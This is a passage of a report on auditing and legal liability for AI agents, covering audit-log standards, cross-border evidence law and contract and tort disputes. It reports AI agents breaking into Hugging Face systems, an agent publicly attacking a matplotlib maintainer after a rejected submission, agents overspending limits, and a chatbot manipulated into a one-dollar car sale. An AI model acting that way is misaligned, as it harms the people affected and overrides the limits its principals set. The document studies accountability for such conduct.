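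The draft also allows a cheaper arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. The purchasing agent and the seller's system would each hold records of both sides of the exchange, with no third company to pay. This works reasonably well if the two sides have opposing interests, since neither is likely to help the other alter the record of the order, but less well if both agents have the same operator.

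A record can optionally include attestation, which ties it to the environment that produced it. In the weakest form, the agent signs a statement about itself. In a stronger form, secure hardware measures which software is running, and a separate verifier checks the measurement. The manufacturer could then confirm that the purchasing agent was running version 3.2 when it placed the order. If no such evidence exists, the record can include that fact.

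The other kind of evidence is a receipt from a transparency log, a register where anyone authorised can add entries but nobody should be able to remove them. The auditing service sends the log a signed record, or just its hash, and gets back a signed receipt. Attestation helps establish that a record is authentic, while the receipt proves that the record existed with exactly this content when the log registered it.

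The draft covers using records after an agent has acted, but not using them to stop the agent while it is working. The manufacturer therefore still needs separate software to enforce limits on the agent.

### A refusal in July and a session in November

The IETF has not adopted the architecture, and the September version is an individual draft. In May, Kühlewind (2026) tried to start a working group by requesting a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether the IETF should take up a subject, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

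Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a proposed charter at the same time. Under it, the group would write technical specifications but not define auditing policies or compliance rules. The group could therefore standardise how the manufacturer and the seller record an order, but not whether they must do so or how long they must keep the record.

In reply to the charter, Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or other logins instead of OAuth. This is a serious objection for shopping agents, because most agent orders on Forter's network go through ordinary web pages, where the agent often has only a cookie from the customer's login. An audit context that travels only in OAuth tokens would miss these orders. The draft's alternative, putting the context in the request's headers, could cover them if shops agreed to store it.

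The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history. The session took place at the next opportunity, the IETF meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Flanagan lists it among the meetings there that dealt with identifying agents.

The IETF agenda for the session ruled out presentations of draft solutions. It set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, and ten minutes for questions to the room. Speakers had five minutes for each of three uses: consumer agents, setting up cloud services within companies, and auditing audio and text. None of these is specifically about sales between companies. After a session of this kind, the IETF's steering group decides whether to create a working group, and it may ask for a narrower charter first.

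### How a log exposes later changes

A transparency log relies on hashes. Suppose it has four entries, e₁ to e₄, and the third is the order for 400 bearings. The log first computes a hash of each entry, xᵢ = H(eᵢ). It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the results together, to get a single value called the root:

R = H(H(x₁, x₂), H(x₃, x₄)).

The log signs R and gives the seller a receipt containing x₄ and H(x₁, x₂). The seller already has the order, so it can compute x₃, combine it with the values in the receipt and check that the result is R. If someone later changes 400 to 40 in the log, x₃ and the root both change. The new root won't match the one the seller holds, and the log's signature on the old root proves that the log used to have different contents.

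This remains practical for very large logs because each doubling in size adds only one hash to the receipt, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. When the log grows, a short proof can also show that all the old entries are still there, in the same order.

Someone other than the log's operator has to keep a receipt or a signed root. If the Californian company ran its own log and nobody else had a copy of any root, it could change the order, recompute every hash and present a consistent log. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log, one for the manufacturer and one for the seller. Each would pass every check until the two companies compared roots. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that anyone worried about this should register records with several logs and check that they agree.

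### False and missing entries

The log does not check whether its entries are true. If the purchasing agent writes that the manager approved 400 bearings when nobody did, the log will preserve the false approval unchanged. An approval that the manager signed with their own key, on a screen the agent doesn't control, would be much better evidence.

An operator can also easily hide an order by never registering it. Numbering the records helps a little, since an auditor who finds records 16 and 18 will ask about record 17. But the operator can leave an order out before assigning it a number, or stop recording altogether. The seller's records are the best protection, because if the seller accepted an order and the agent has no matching record, something is missing.

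The time on a receipt proves that the record existed by then, but not that the event happened at the time the record gives. Suppose the manufacturer complains on 20 November, and on 21 November the operator registers an approval dated 3 November. The receipt will show the delay, and a court can decide what it means. The parties could agree to register each order within, say, ten minutes, so that late entries stand out.

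Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the companies in every role collude. Refusal seems the more likely problem in trade, since a seller that has shipped the wrong goods may not want a record of the order.

### An intruder with a known operator

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trail in this case led to a known operator that could stop the agents and had its own records.

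Tracing an intrusion to an operator usually takes two sets of records. The victim's logs contain the times of the requests, the network addresses they came from and the accounts the intruder used. An address may lead only to a cloud provider that rents computers to thousands of customers. The operator's logs can show which instance of the agent was sending requests at those times and what task it had. An operator that searches its own logs and reports a match can save the victim months of legal work.

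A credential would probably have helped Hugging Face identify the operator sooner, but only if OpenAI's network had added it to all outgoing traffic, because an agent that is breaking into a system can't be relied on to sign its requests. If the network signs them, the victim could look up the operator from a single logged request, and the operator could use an instance identifier to find which copy to stop.

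The signature would be lost if the agent sent its traffic through someone else's computer. If the agent used a stolen account, the victim might see nothing unusual until after the damage. No credential would have prevented the intrusion, because a credential that states what an agent may do has no effect on a system the agent enters by another route.

### An operator who stayed hidden

The other case concerns matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI.

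The agent's own website described it as an AI agent, but its operator's identity was secret. Shambaugh saw that the account was active day and night, which suggested that software was running it but did not help identify the operator. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, and someone eventually did, anonymously. This person described the agent as an experiment and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication.

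GitHub, which hosted the project, would normally have an email address and network addresses for the account. If the agent used a model over the internet, the model's provider would also have had a customer to bill. A private person usually needs a court order to get this information, and an email address may not identify anyone. If the operator had run an open-weight model on a home computer, there would have been no model provider to ask.

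A voluntary credential would have changed nothing, because an operator who wants to stay anonymous won't use one. GitHub could instead require every agent account to have an operator of record, perhaps with the name held in escrow. MJ Rathbun openly presented itself as an agent, so the rule would have applied to it. But the next operator might present the agent as a person, and GitHub would then have to detect that the account belonged to an agent.

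Audit records could have helped people check the anonymous operator's denial. The operator published the instructions that had supposedly shaped the agent's character, but nobody could verify that they were in force when the agent wrote the post. If the operator had registered a hash of the instructions beforehand, Shambaugh could have checked the published version against it. The operator could have stayed anonymous, although the check wouldn't have ruled out a private message telling the agent to attack.

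### Obtaining logs from another country

Suppose thieves hijack the purchasing agent, divert €48,000 of bearings to a rented warehouse and disappear. A prosecutor in Munich opens a fraud case and needs the Californian company's logs. The prosecutor must first stop the company from deleting them.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets the prosecutor send an order directly to the company's representative in the EU, wherever the company stores the data. A preservation order requires the company to keep the logs for 60 days, and the prosecutor can extend this by 30. Under a production order, the company must then hand them over within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency such as a threat to someone's life. Companies that disobey risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

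The prosecutor can demand the customer's name and contact details in any criminal investigation. To get messages and most records of network traffic, the prosecutor needs a judge's approval and, in general, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as fraud does in Germany.

The Californian company may dispute that the Regulation covers it. It has a customer in the EU, the Munich seller that ordered the video, but the rules apply only to certain kinds of service, including communication services and services for which data storage is a defining component. A cloud host clearly qualifies, but a company that sells purchasing agents might argue that storage is incidental to its business. The rules exclude financial services, so they don't cover the payment provider in Singapore.

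American law generally prohibits communication and storage providers from giving a foreign government the content of customers' messages, but allows them to give a customer's name. If the company falls under this law, the prosecutor might learn the customer's name within ten days but still not see the instructions the agent received.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows exceptions to this prohibition. The United States can make agreements with other countries that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements in force. The EU has been negotiating one for years, and neither Germany nor Brazil appears to have its own.

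The Munich prosecutor would therefore have to ask for the instructions through mutual legal assistance. Under that process, the German authorities send a request to the US Department of Justice, which reviews it and passes it to an American prosecutor. That prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant, and the evidence returns by the same route. A review panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The European Commission used the same figure in 2018 when it proposed the e-Evidence rules.

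Many companies keep their logs for less than ten months. Brazilian law, for instance, requires companies that run internet services to keep access records for six months, so the records might no longer exist if the German request arrived in the tenth. Germany, Brazil and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has 24-hour contact points for urgent requests to preserve data. An investigator should ask them to preserve the records on the first day and resolve any dispute about access later.

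American investigators can get data from the Californian company more easily. Under the other half of the CLOUD Act, a provider within American jurisdiction must produce data it controls even if it stores the data in Frankfurt. A Brazilian court may also be able to order the company to produce its logs. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that courts can do this with foreign technology companies that serve users in Brazil, without going through a treaty. A Brazilian court could then order the company to disclose the same instructions that American law forbids it to send.

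All of these routes are for criminal cases, so they don't help a seller whose only problem is an unpaid invoice. A private company has to use the slower civil procedures or arrange access beforehand. Arranging access beforehand seems much better. The manufacturer's contract with the operator could require the operator to keep records for three years and deliver them within five working days. The manufacturer could make a matching promise to the seller in their framework contract. These terms don't help against a thief, but most disputes over bearings will be between companies that know each other's names.

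### Privacy and trade secrets

A full record of the agent's bearings order includes rival suppliers' prices, the most the manufacturer was willing to pay and perhaps its production plans. In a dispute, the seller would like to see the agent's whole history, but it could use it to raise its price next time.

Publishing only hashes in the transparency log solves part of the confidentiality problem. The company keeps the content, and an auditor can check a disclosed document against its hash. The company should add a secret random number to each document before hashing it, as identity wallets do. Otherwise, a competitor could find a confidential price by hashing the document with every likely price and comparing the results with the log.

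Even a well-protected hash reveals that something happened and when. A competitor that sees the manufacturer's agent register 50 entries in one night may guess that the manufacturer is looking for a new supplier. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the audit context also exposes a job's rough size, its structure and the identity or pseudonym of every earlier participant. The Munich seller could learn from it that the sourcing agent had already contacted six other companies.

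They suggest replacing the list of earlier participants, when a request leaves the manufacturer's systems, with a meaningless reference that only the manufacturer's audit store can look up. They also suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the shared one so that only a named auditor can read it. The drawback, as with any pairwise identifier, is that victims can no longer link their cases by comparing identifiers.

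Personal data is also a problem because EU law gives people a right to have it deleted in many circumstances, but nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log. Companies can store names and messages in their own systems instead of the log, then delete them when necessary, along with the secret random numbers. The hashes left in the log should then be useless to anyone, although regulators may still treat some of them as personal data.

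The best compromise for companies is probably to keep the order, the mandate and the check results for as long as a claim is possible, and to delete the agent's full conversation much sooner unless someone reports a problem. If a dispute arises, an independent expert can read the conversation and report only on the disputed step. The expert could confirm that the number changed from 40 to 400 without telling the seller what its rivals had offered.

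Flanagan warns that traceability can make it easier to link a person's activities, so private individuals need stronger protection. It makes little sense to keep a personal agent's full log for three years because the agent bought a train ticket. A record of the limit the traveller set and a receipt for the ticket would normally be enough, and the traveller's own device could hold both.

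## Deciding who is bound by a contract an agent made abroad

The São Paulo manufacturer's mandate allows its purchasing agent to spend only €50,000 an order. Suppose the software that should enforce this limit fails, and the agent orders 1,500 bearings at €120 each, for a total of €180,000. The Munich seller accepts the order and ships the bearings on thirty days' credit. The manufacturer refuses the delivery and the invoice because it never allowed an order of that size.

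The seller can prove that the order came from the agent, but this doesn't show that the manufacturer has to pay. The seller first needs attribution, a legal rule or finding that treats the agent's action as the act of a particular person or company. In 2024, UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for such rules. Like UNCITRAL's 2022 model law, it has force only in countries that enact it, but its two main rules show what the dispute depends on.

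### Who uses the agent

Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The official guide to the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, so an action can't be attributed to the system itself.

Both the Californian company, which runs the agent, and the manufacturer, which gives it work, could count as the user here. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls its settings, who benefits from the action, the purpose of the contract and the usual practice between the parties. A court would probably treat the manufacturer as the user, because it set the spending limits and would have received the bearings. UNCITRAL considered this kind of arrangement, and a company that merely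 offers the system as a service isn't automatically its user. The answer might be different if the Californian company bought bearings in bulk and resold them to its customers.

Under Article 7, the manufacturer can't avoid attribution just because the order was unexpected. Attribution identifies the company behind the order, but whether that company must pay depends on other law and, in countries that adopt it, on Article 8.

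### Whether the seller could see the limit

Under Article 8, the seller can't rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

The manufacturer's own expectations are hard to judge. During the drafting, some participants described an unexpected action as one that leads to a contract the party would not have made, or would have made only on fundamentally different terms. The €180,000 order, at 3.6 times the limit, fits that description. The seller could reply that agents are known to overspend. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which shopping agents bought phones at well above the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% when the budget was mid-range. The seller's argument would be much stronger if the manufacturer's records included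 several oversized orders that its software had already blocked that month.

The seller's knowledge depends mainly on what the agent presented:

| What the seller had when it accepted | Likely result if the manufacturer could not have expected the order |
|---|---|
| The mandate, with its €50,000 limit | The seller can't enforce the order |
| A link to the mandate, which its software never opened | The same, if a careful seller would have opened it |
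| A credential that names the manufacturer but gives no limits | The manufacturer has to pay |
| An order through an ordinary web form | The manufacturer has to pay, unless the order was obviously out of character |

A credential can therefore move a €180,000 loss from one company to the other. It protects the manufacturer only if it states the limits. A credential that names the manufacturer but omits the limits could leave it worse off, because the seller would have more reason to believe that the order is genuine and authorised.

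The mandate also protects the seller. If the agent had ordered €48,000 of bearings that the manufacturer didn't want, the seller could show that the signed mandate allowed an order of that size. Article 8 covers interference by outsiders as well as software errors, so the manufacturer could argue that a third party's hidden instruction had misled its agent. But an honest seller would have had no reason to suspect this.

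Article 8 gives sellers an incentive not to ask for a mandate, since a seller that never asks is less likely to know about a limit. This should matter less if mandates become common, because a court could then expect a careful seller to ask for one before shipping €180,000 of goods on credit. Ignorance of a limit also won't help a customer who is clearly exploiting a machine. Gilbert + Tobin mention a man who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. He could hardly have believed the dealer expected this.

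Under Article 8, the seller can rely on the whole order or none of it, so an order the seller can't rely on isn't reduced to €50,000 of bearings. The article also doesn't assign the burden of proof, so the outcome may depend on whether either company kept a record of what the seller received. The Model Law gives the seller no right to demand the mandate, or even the name of the company behind the agent. UNCITRAL considered a disclosure rule but left the subject to other laws.

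UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional, and put it in square brackets, because many participants thought that existing law could already deal with unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. Two countries could therefore both enact the Model Law and still decide the manufacturer's case differently.

### Where the Model Law applies

No country appears to have enacted the whole Model Law yet, and neither Brazil nor Germany has adopted its rules on attribution and unexpected actions. A status table UNCITRAL published in May 2025 has no column for the Model Law. The Commonwealth's own model law on digital trade is also meant to promote the Model Law, according to Slaw, but the Commonwealth text still needs national legislation.

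In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which provides that a contract between two automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The Act contains no equivalent of Article 7 or 8, and it takes effect only when the government proclaims a date. Once the Act is in force, the agent's involvement wouldn't by itself invalidate the order, but a Mauritian court would have to use ordinary contract law to decide whether the manufacturer must pay.

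Kern reports in *From Code to Consent* that the United Arab Emirates has gone further, with a law on trading through modern technology that gives such technology legal capacity and makes the business owner liable for what it does. Kern worries that two countries may both accept contracts made by AI but treat an unexpected order differently, with one cancelling it and the other enforcing it.

### Electronic agents in American law

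Every American state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which covers contracts made by "electronic agents." It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

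Under UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The seller can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked, so a valid signature from the agent's key would be good evidence. The official comments treat the electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

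UETA has no general rule like Article 8, but it does have a rule for errors that a security procedure should catch. Suppose the manufacturer and the seller had agreed to compare every order with the mandate. If the manufacturer followed the procedure and the seller skipped a check that would have revealed the error, the manufacturer could cancel the order's effect. In this dispute, however, the manufacturer's own software failed, so the manufacturer may not qualify. A court would also have to accept that an order above the limit is an "error".

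UETA has another rule for people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 400 instead of 40 and gets no chance to correct it. The rule doesn't help the manufacturer, because the agent made the mistake, not an individual. Under UETA, ordinary contract law, including the law of mistake, governs most unexpected orders.

### Whose knowledge counts

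If the seller's own software accepted the order, perhaps no employee in Munich saw the mandate either. *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, is the best-known case on what a company knows when only its programs took part in a transaction.

Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded there through a program. As Gilbert + Tobin recount, a technical fault cut the platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program switched to a fallback price set by its programmer, while other customers' positions were being sold automatically at the best price on the platform. B2C2 received bitcoin at a rate about 250 times better than the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

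Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake because any human trader would have noticed the absurd price. The Singapore courts rejected this. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the judges looked at what the programmer knew. The programmer had not set the fallback price to exploit someone else's mistake, so B2C2 won. One appeal judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts.

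The majority's approach would help a seller whose programmer had never thought about spending limits and hurt one whose software was designed to ignore the €50,000 limit it received. The Model Law is closer to Mance's view, because what the seller should have known also matters under it. That approach is better for mandates, because a seller that asks for a signed limit shouldn't benefit from using software that doesn't read it.

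*Quoine* is also an uncertain guide for an agent built on a language model. The purchasing agent can respond differently to the same catalogue on different days, so its programmer may have had no particular order in mind. A court could instead look at what the manufacturer knew when it set the agent's mandate and deployed it.

The manufacturer is unlikely to succeed by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay.

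*Moffatt* will often be of limited use to courts because the tribunal awarded damages for a careless misstatement and did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. And the customer had no reason to distrust the chatbot, unlike a seller that has a signed limit on the agent's authority in its files.

The most prominent recent ruling on a shopping agent came in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool. But that case was about access to Amazon's computers, so it is also of limited help on contracts. Whether a company must honour an order from an AI agent that exceeded its limits remains largely untested.

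### The law that governs the sale

A German court could probably hear the seller's claim, because payment was due in Munich. It would start with the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. Brazil and Germany have both joined the convention, according to UNCITRAL's table. It applies automatically to a sale between businesses in two member countries unless the businesses exclude it.

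The convention sets out how an offer and an acceptance form a contract, but it has no rule for software. A court may still be able to settle the case using the convention's rule on interpretation. Under that rule, a court reads a statement as its sender intended if the recipient knew that intention or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, the court asks how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood the statement. An order for €180,000 with a €50,000 mandate attached contradicts itself, and a reasonable seller would ask about it before shipping. The attached mandate could therefore protect the manufacturer without new legislation.

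The result could be different in countries that opted out of the convention's rule that a sale needs no particular form. Kern lists Argentina, Chile, Russia and Viet Nam among them, and concludes that an AI system can't make a binding order if either company is based in one. This is probably too strong, because courts disagree about whether the opt-out always makes writing compulsory, and some national laws accept an electronic record as writing. Brazil has not opted out, but a manufacturer in Buenos Aires would need legal advice before using the agent for imports.

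The convention leaves the validity of a contract, including most questions of mistake, to national law. A German court would use the EU's Rome I Regulation to determine which country's law applies. If the parties haven't chosen a law, Rome I generally applies the law of the seller's country to a sale of goods, so German law would govern these questions.

German law might let the manufacturer cancel its order for mistake if it acted promptly. In a 2005 case, a shop's employee correctly entered a laptop's price as €2,650, but the shop's software changed it to €245. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the shop to cancel the sale. The manufacturer's case is less certain because the purchasing agent may have ordered the 1,500 bearings after judging them a bargain, and German law usually doesn't let a buyer cancel because its reasons for buying were mistaken.

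A buyer that cancels for mistake has to compensate the seller for relying on the order. If shipping cost €6,000 and the seller expected a profit of €30,000, the seller would recover the €6,000 but not the lost profit. It would recover nothing if it knew or should have known of the mistake, so here too the visible mandate shifts the loss to the seller.

The manufacturer might also try to rely on Brazilian law to show that it never consented. Kern writes that a party can always do this, but Rome I allows it only if judging the party's conduct by the otherwise applicable law would be unreasonable. A company that sends an agent to buy from foreign suppliers would struggle to meet that condition.

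A Brazilian court would use its own rules to decide which country's law applies, and under these rules it has traditionally been the law of the country of whoever made the offer. The manufacturer probably made the offer if the agent filled in an order form, but the seller made it if the seller's system had sent a binding quote. When two agents exchange thirty messages in a minute, the companies may well disagree about which message was the offer.

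### Whether software can be an agent in law

Rome I does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party, a question that could decide the dispute. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a representative, such as a broker who buys for a client. If the purchasing agent counts as such a representative, a German court would have to use a separate national rule to determine which law governs its powers.

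Most legal systems don't accept software as a representative, because a representative has to be a person or a company. Kern reports that the prevailing view in Germany treats an AI system as its user's tool. On this view, a company that uses the system shows a general intention to make contracts, which covers the system's later orders if they appear binding to the seller. The Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach to an airline's booking system in 2012, holding that a declaration comes from the person who uses the system, not from the computer.

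The Californian company is a more plausible representative than its software. It is a legal person, it agreed to buy on the manufacturer's behalf, and it runs the system that places the orders. The same purchase could therefore fall under different laws in a German court:

| How the court sees the arrangement | What it has to decide | Law that probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| The software is the manufacturer's tool | Whether the order is the manufacturer's own statement | The sales convention and German law |
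| The Californian company is a representative | Whether it had the power to bind the manufacturer | California law, if the seller could tell where the company was based |
| The software itself is a representative | Whether software can have such a power | Unclear, since software has no home or place of business |

If the Californian company is the representative and exceeded its powers, the seller may have a claim against it instead. Such a claim usually fails if the seller knew about the limit.

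The mandate could remove part of this uncertainty with a field naming the law that governs the representative's powers, which would be easy to add. The German rule lets the principal choose this law in advance, provided that the representative and the seller both know of the choice. Rome I also excludes the question of whether a company's officer can bind it, so the finance director's power to sign the mandate would still depend mainly on Brazilian company law.

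Gilbert + Tobin describe two theories that avoid treating software as a person. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", so courts could borrow from the law of representation without giving the software any rights. Another writer, Oliver, thinks a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts has made an open offer on whatever terms the program negotiates, so there is no need to ask what the program intended.

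Both theories protect the manufacturer if the seller saw the mandate. A seller that knows a representative's limit can't claim to have relied on a wider power, and an open offer with a stated limit of €50,000 doesn't extend to €180,000. If the seller saw no mandate, Oliver's theory would bind the manufacturer almost automatically, but under Scholz's the seller would probably have to show that the manufacturer had made the agent appear to have the necessary power, for example by giving it a company credential.

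### When the buyer is a consumer

If a private person's agent buys something unwanted, the sales convention generally doesn't apply, because it excludes goods bought for personal use. Consumer law often protects buyers better. People who buy online in the EU can usually return goods within 14 days without giving a reason, and Brazil allows seven. When buyers can return the goods, it matters much less whether the agent exceeded its instructions. But these rights have exceptions, and in the EU they don't generally cover a plane ticket that an agent booked for the wrong day.

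Under Rome I, if a shop directs its business to a consumer's country, its choice of law can't remove the protection of that country's mandatory rules. This condition may become a problem with agents. A person in Germany might never find a small Korean shop that sells only to Koreans, but an agent searching worldwide could find it and place an order. The shop didn't seek German customers, so the buyer may have to rely on Korean law.

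### What the Hague Conference has left open

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) drafts treaties on which country's law applies and which courts can hear a case. In January 2026, its secretariat listed the unsettled questions about automated contracts in *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*, a paper for the HCCH's governing council.

The secretariat asked where the parties to an automated contract are located, and what should connect the contract to a country if the parties haven't chosen a law or court. It also questioned whether traditional ideas about forming and performing a contract still fit such transactions. Other open questions were how existing treaties apply to disputes over AI, what happens when countries regulate automated contracts differently, and how far consumer protection should limit the parties' freedom to choose a law.

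Credentials can help establish where the company behind an agent is located. The agent may run on servers in Ireland under an American web address, but a company identifier in the mandate links it to a manufacturer in São Paulo. Such evidence is useful under the Mauritian Act, for example, because neither the location of a company's equipment nor a national domain name is enough to establish its place of business. A credential can't resolve the other questions, because they require choosing between the laws of different countries.

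In March, the council told the secretariat to keep monitoring the subject as resources allow, according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). The secretariat will report in 2027. Any work on a legal framework would need a separate decision, so a treaty is probably years away. HCCH and UNCITRAL also planned a joint meeting in Vienna for November, but ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) lists the meeting's subjects as digital platforms, digital payments and digital assets as collateral.

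### Terms the companies can agree on now

The manufacturer and the seller can settle much of this themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for a framework contract or an online marketplace's rules. It was drafted for the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation that proposes legal reforms, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May version is a working draft that the institute has not approved. ICLRC, which observed UNCITRAL's July session, reports that UNCITRAL told its secretariat to cooperate with the institute on such terms.

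The draft's basic rule is that each company bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. The companies then choose a definition of an "unexpected outcome". It can be an action outside the contract's limits, one the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the settings the user gave the system in accordance with the contract.

For the bearings, a limit in the contract is the best choice. If the framework contract limits each order to €50,000, nobody has to argue about what the manufacturer should have expected. A definition based on the user's settings would be risky for the seller, which can't see those settings unless the agent presents them in a mandate.

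The companies also have to choose what happens after an unexpected outcome, and the draft offers four versions:

- The manufacturer isn't bound, and the clause doesn't require it to notify the seller.
- The manufacturer can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the order, and the two companies then review it and may agree to set it aside.
- The manufacturer isn't bound and must promptly reject the order, but it can choose to accept it instead.
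- The manufacturer isn't bound if it promptly rejects the order, and is bound if it doesn't.

The version without notice would let the manufacturer wait to see whether the price of bearings rises before deciding to complain. Under the review version, the seller could refuse to release the manufacturer. The third version doesn't settle what happens if the manufacturer stays silent. The last version is the clearest for a seller with goods to ship, but the companies should replace "promptly" with a deadline, such as one working day. The seller should wait until the deadline has passed before sending a large order.

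Under another clause, each company promises that its system's settings match the contract. If the manufacturer forgot to enter the €50,000 limit, it might not be bound by the order but might still owe damages for breaking this promise. The companies should state which result they want.

The contract can also restrict which systems the companies may use. Suppose an annex lists version 3.2 of the purchasing agent, and the Californian company upgrades it to 3.3. Under one version of the clause, a company that uses an unlisted system bears all the effects of the system's actions, compensates the other side for any losses and can lose the right to object to unexpected outcomes. The manufacturer would then have to pay the €180,000 because of an upgrade it may not have known about. The draft also lets the companies describe what a system must be able to do instead of listing products, which would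 be safer for software that changes often.

The draft's four clauses don't choose a governing law or a court, so the companies should add both. They could also agree to arbitration, since UNCITRAL lists Brazil and Germany as parties to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. None of these terms would bind the Californian operator or the Singapore payment provider unless they signed too. Like any framework contract, the terms also don't help with a first purchase from an unfamiliar seller.

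### Whether existing contract law is enough

UNCITRAL's drafters assumed that courts can apply existing contract law to automated systems, and added rules only where they saw a particular obstacle. The €180,000 order supports that assumption, because if the seller saw the mandate, the manufacturer has a good defence under the sales convention's rule on interpretation, the law of representation and the theory of an open offer. A company that uses a machine to buy has also chosen to take some risk, and the seller shouldn't have to investigate how the machine works.

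Critics object that contract law depends on intention, which may be missing when software chooses the terms. Scholz argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. An instruction to "keep the factory supplied" is weak evidence that the manufacturer wanted 1,500 bearings at €120. Gilbert + Tobin add that a test of reasonable expectations is uncertain when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did, and when surprises are a normal part of using AI.

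A detailed mandate answers much of this objection, because it records what the manufacturer is willing to accept, and does so before the agent starts work. Where there is no mandate, courts can still hold the manufacturer to what its conduct led the seller to believe, as they do with careless human buyers. This may be harsh on a small company that didn't understand its agent, but otherwise the seller would bear a risk it couldn't control.

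Kern's objection about differences between countries is harder to answer. Each court may have a workable rule, but the manufacturer and the seller can't be sure which rule will apply until they know where the case will be heard and whether the judge regards the agent as a tool. Wider adoption of the Model Law would help with attribution, but it would help less with unexpected orders as long as Article 8 is optional. Companies that trade regularly would do better to put the limit and the governing law in their contract.

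## Recovering losses when an agent harms someone in another country

An agent can also harm a business that never agreed to deal with it. Suppose the purchasing agent, while comparing prices for the São Paulo manufacturer, visits the website of a bearings dealer in Vienna. The site has an interface that lets the dealer's partners read and update its stock levels, but a configuration error has left the interface open to everyone. The agent tries to look up quantities but sends update commands instead, setting thousands of entries to zero. For a week, the dealer's shop shows most of its bearings as sold out. Repairing the records and recounting the warehouse costs €30,000, and the dealer loses another €60,000 in profit on missed sales.

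The dealer has no contract with the manufacturer, the Californian operator or the model's developer, so the rules on whether an agent's order binds its principal don't help. The dealer has to claim under tort law, which covers harm between strangers.

### Finding a defendant

The dealer can't sue the agent, because software isn't a legal person. The dealer's server log shows a burst of update commands from an address that belongs to a cloud platform, and getting the platform to name the customer who was using the address could take months.

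A credential helps most at this step. If the operator signs all its agents' requests with Web Bot Auth, the signature leads to the operator's web address, and a register of operators could supply the company's legal name. But ordinary server logs often leave out the signature, so the dealer would have it only if it had chosen to save it. If the signature didn't cover the content of the request, it would show that the Californian company's agent contacted the site that afternoon, but not that the agent sent the commands that emptied the records.

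The dealer is less likely to learn who the manufacturer is. An agent that only compares prices has no reason to present its mandate, so the dealer would have to get the manufacturer's name from the operator or from a registry that holds it in escrow.

### A court for companies in California and São Paulo

If the operator were in Munich, the dealer could sue it in Vienna, because EU rules let victims sue where the damage occurred. For defendants outside the EU, those rules mostly leave jurisdiction to national law, and Austria's is narrower. Its special rule for damage claims covers injuries to people and damage to physical things, and gives jurisdiction to the court where the harmful conduct took place. Stock records may not count as a physical thing, and the conduct may have taken place in California.

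A more promising Austrian rule lets a claimant sue a foreign company for money wherever in Austria the company has assets, unless they are worth far less than the claim. Money that a customer owes the company counts as an asset located where the customer is. If a factory in Linz owes the Californian company €80,000, the dealer could probably sue there. The rule doesn't help if the company has no customers or other source of assets in Austria.

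The dealer can always sue each company where it is based, the operator in California and the manufacturer in São Paulo. That means two cases in two languages, and each defendant can blame a company that isn't a party to the case.

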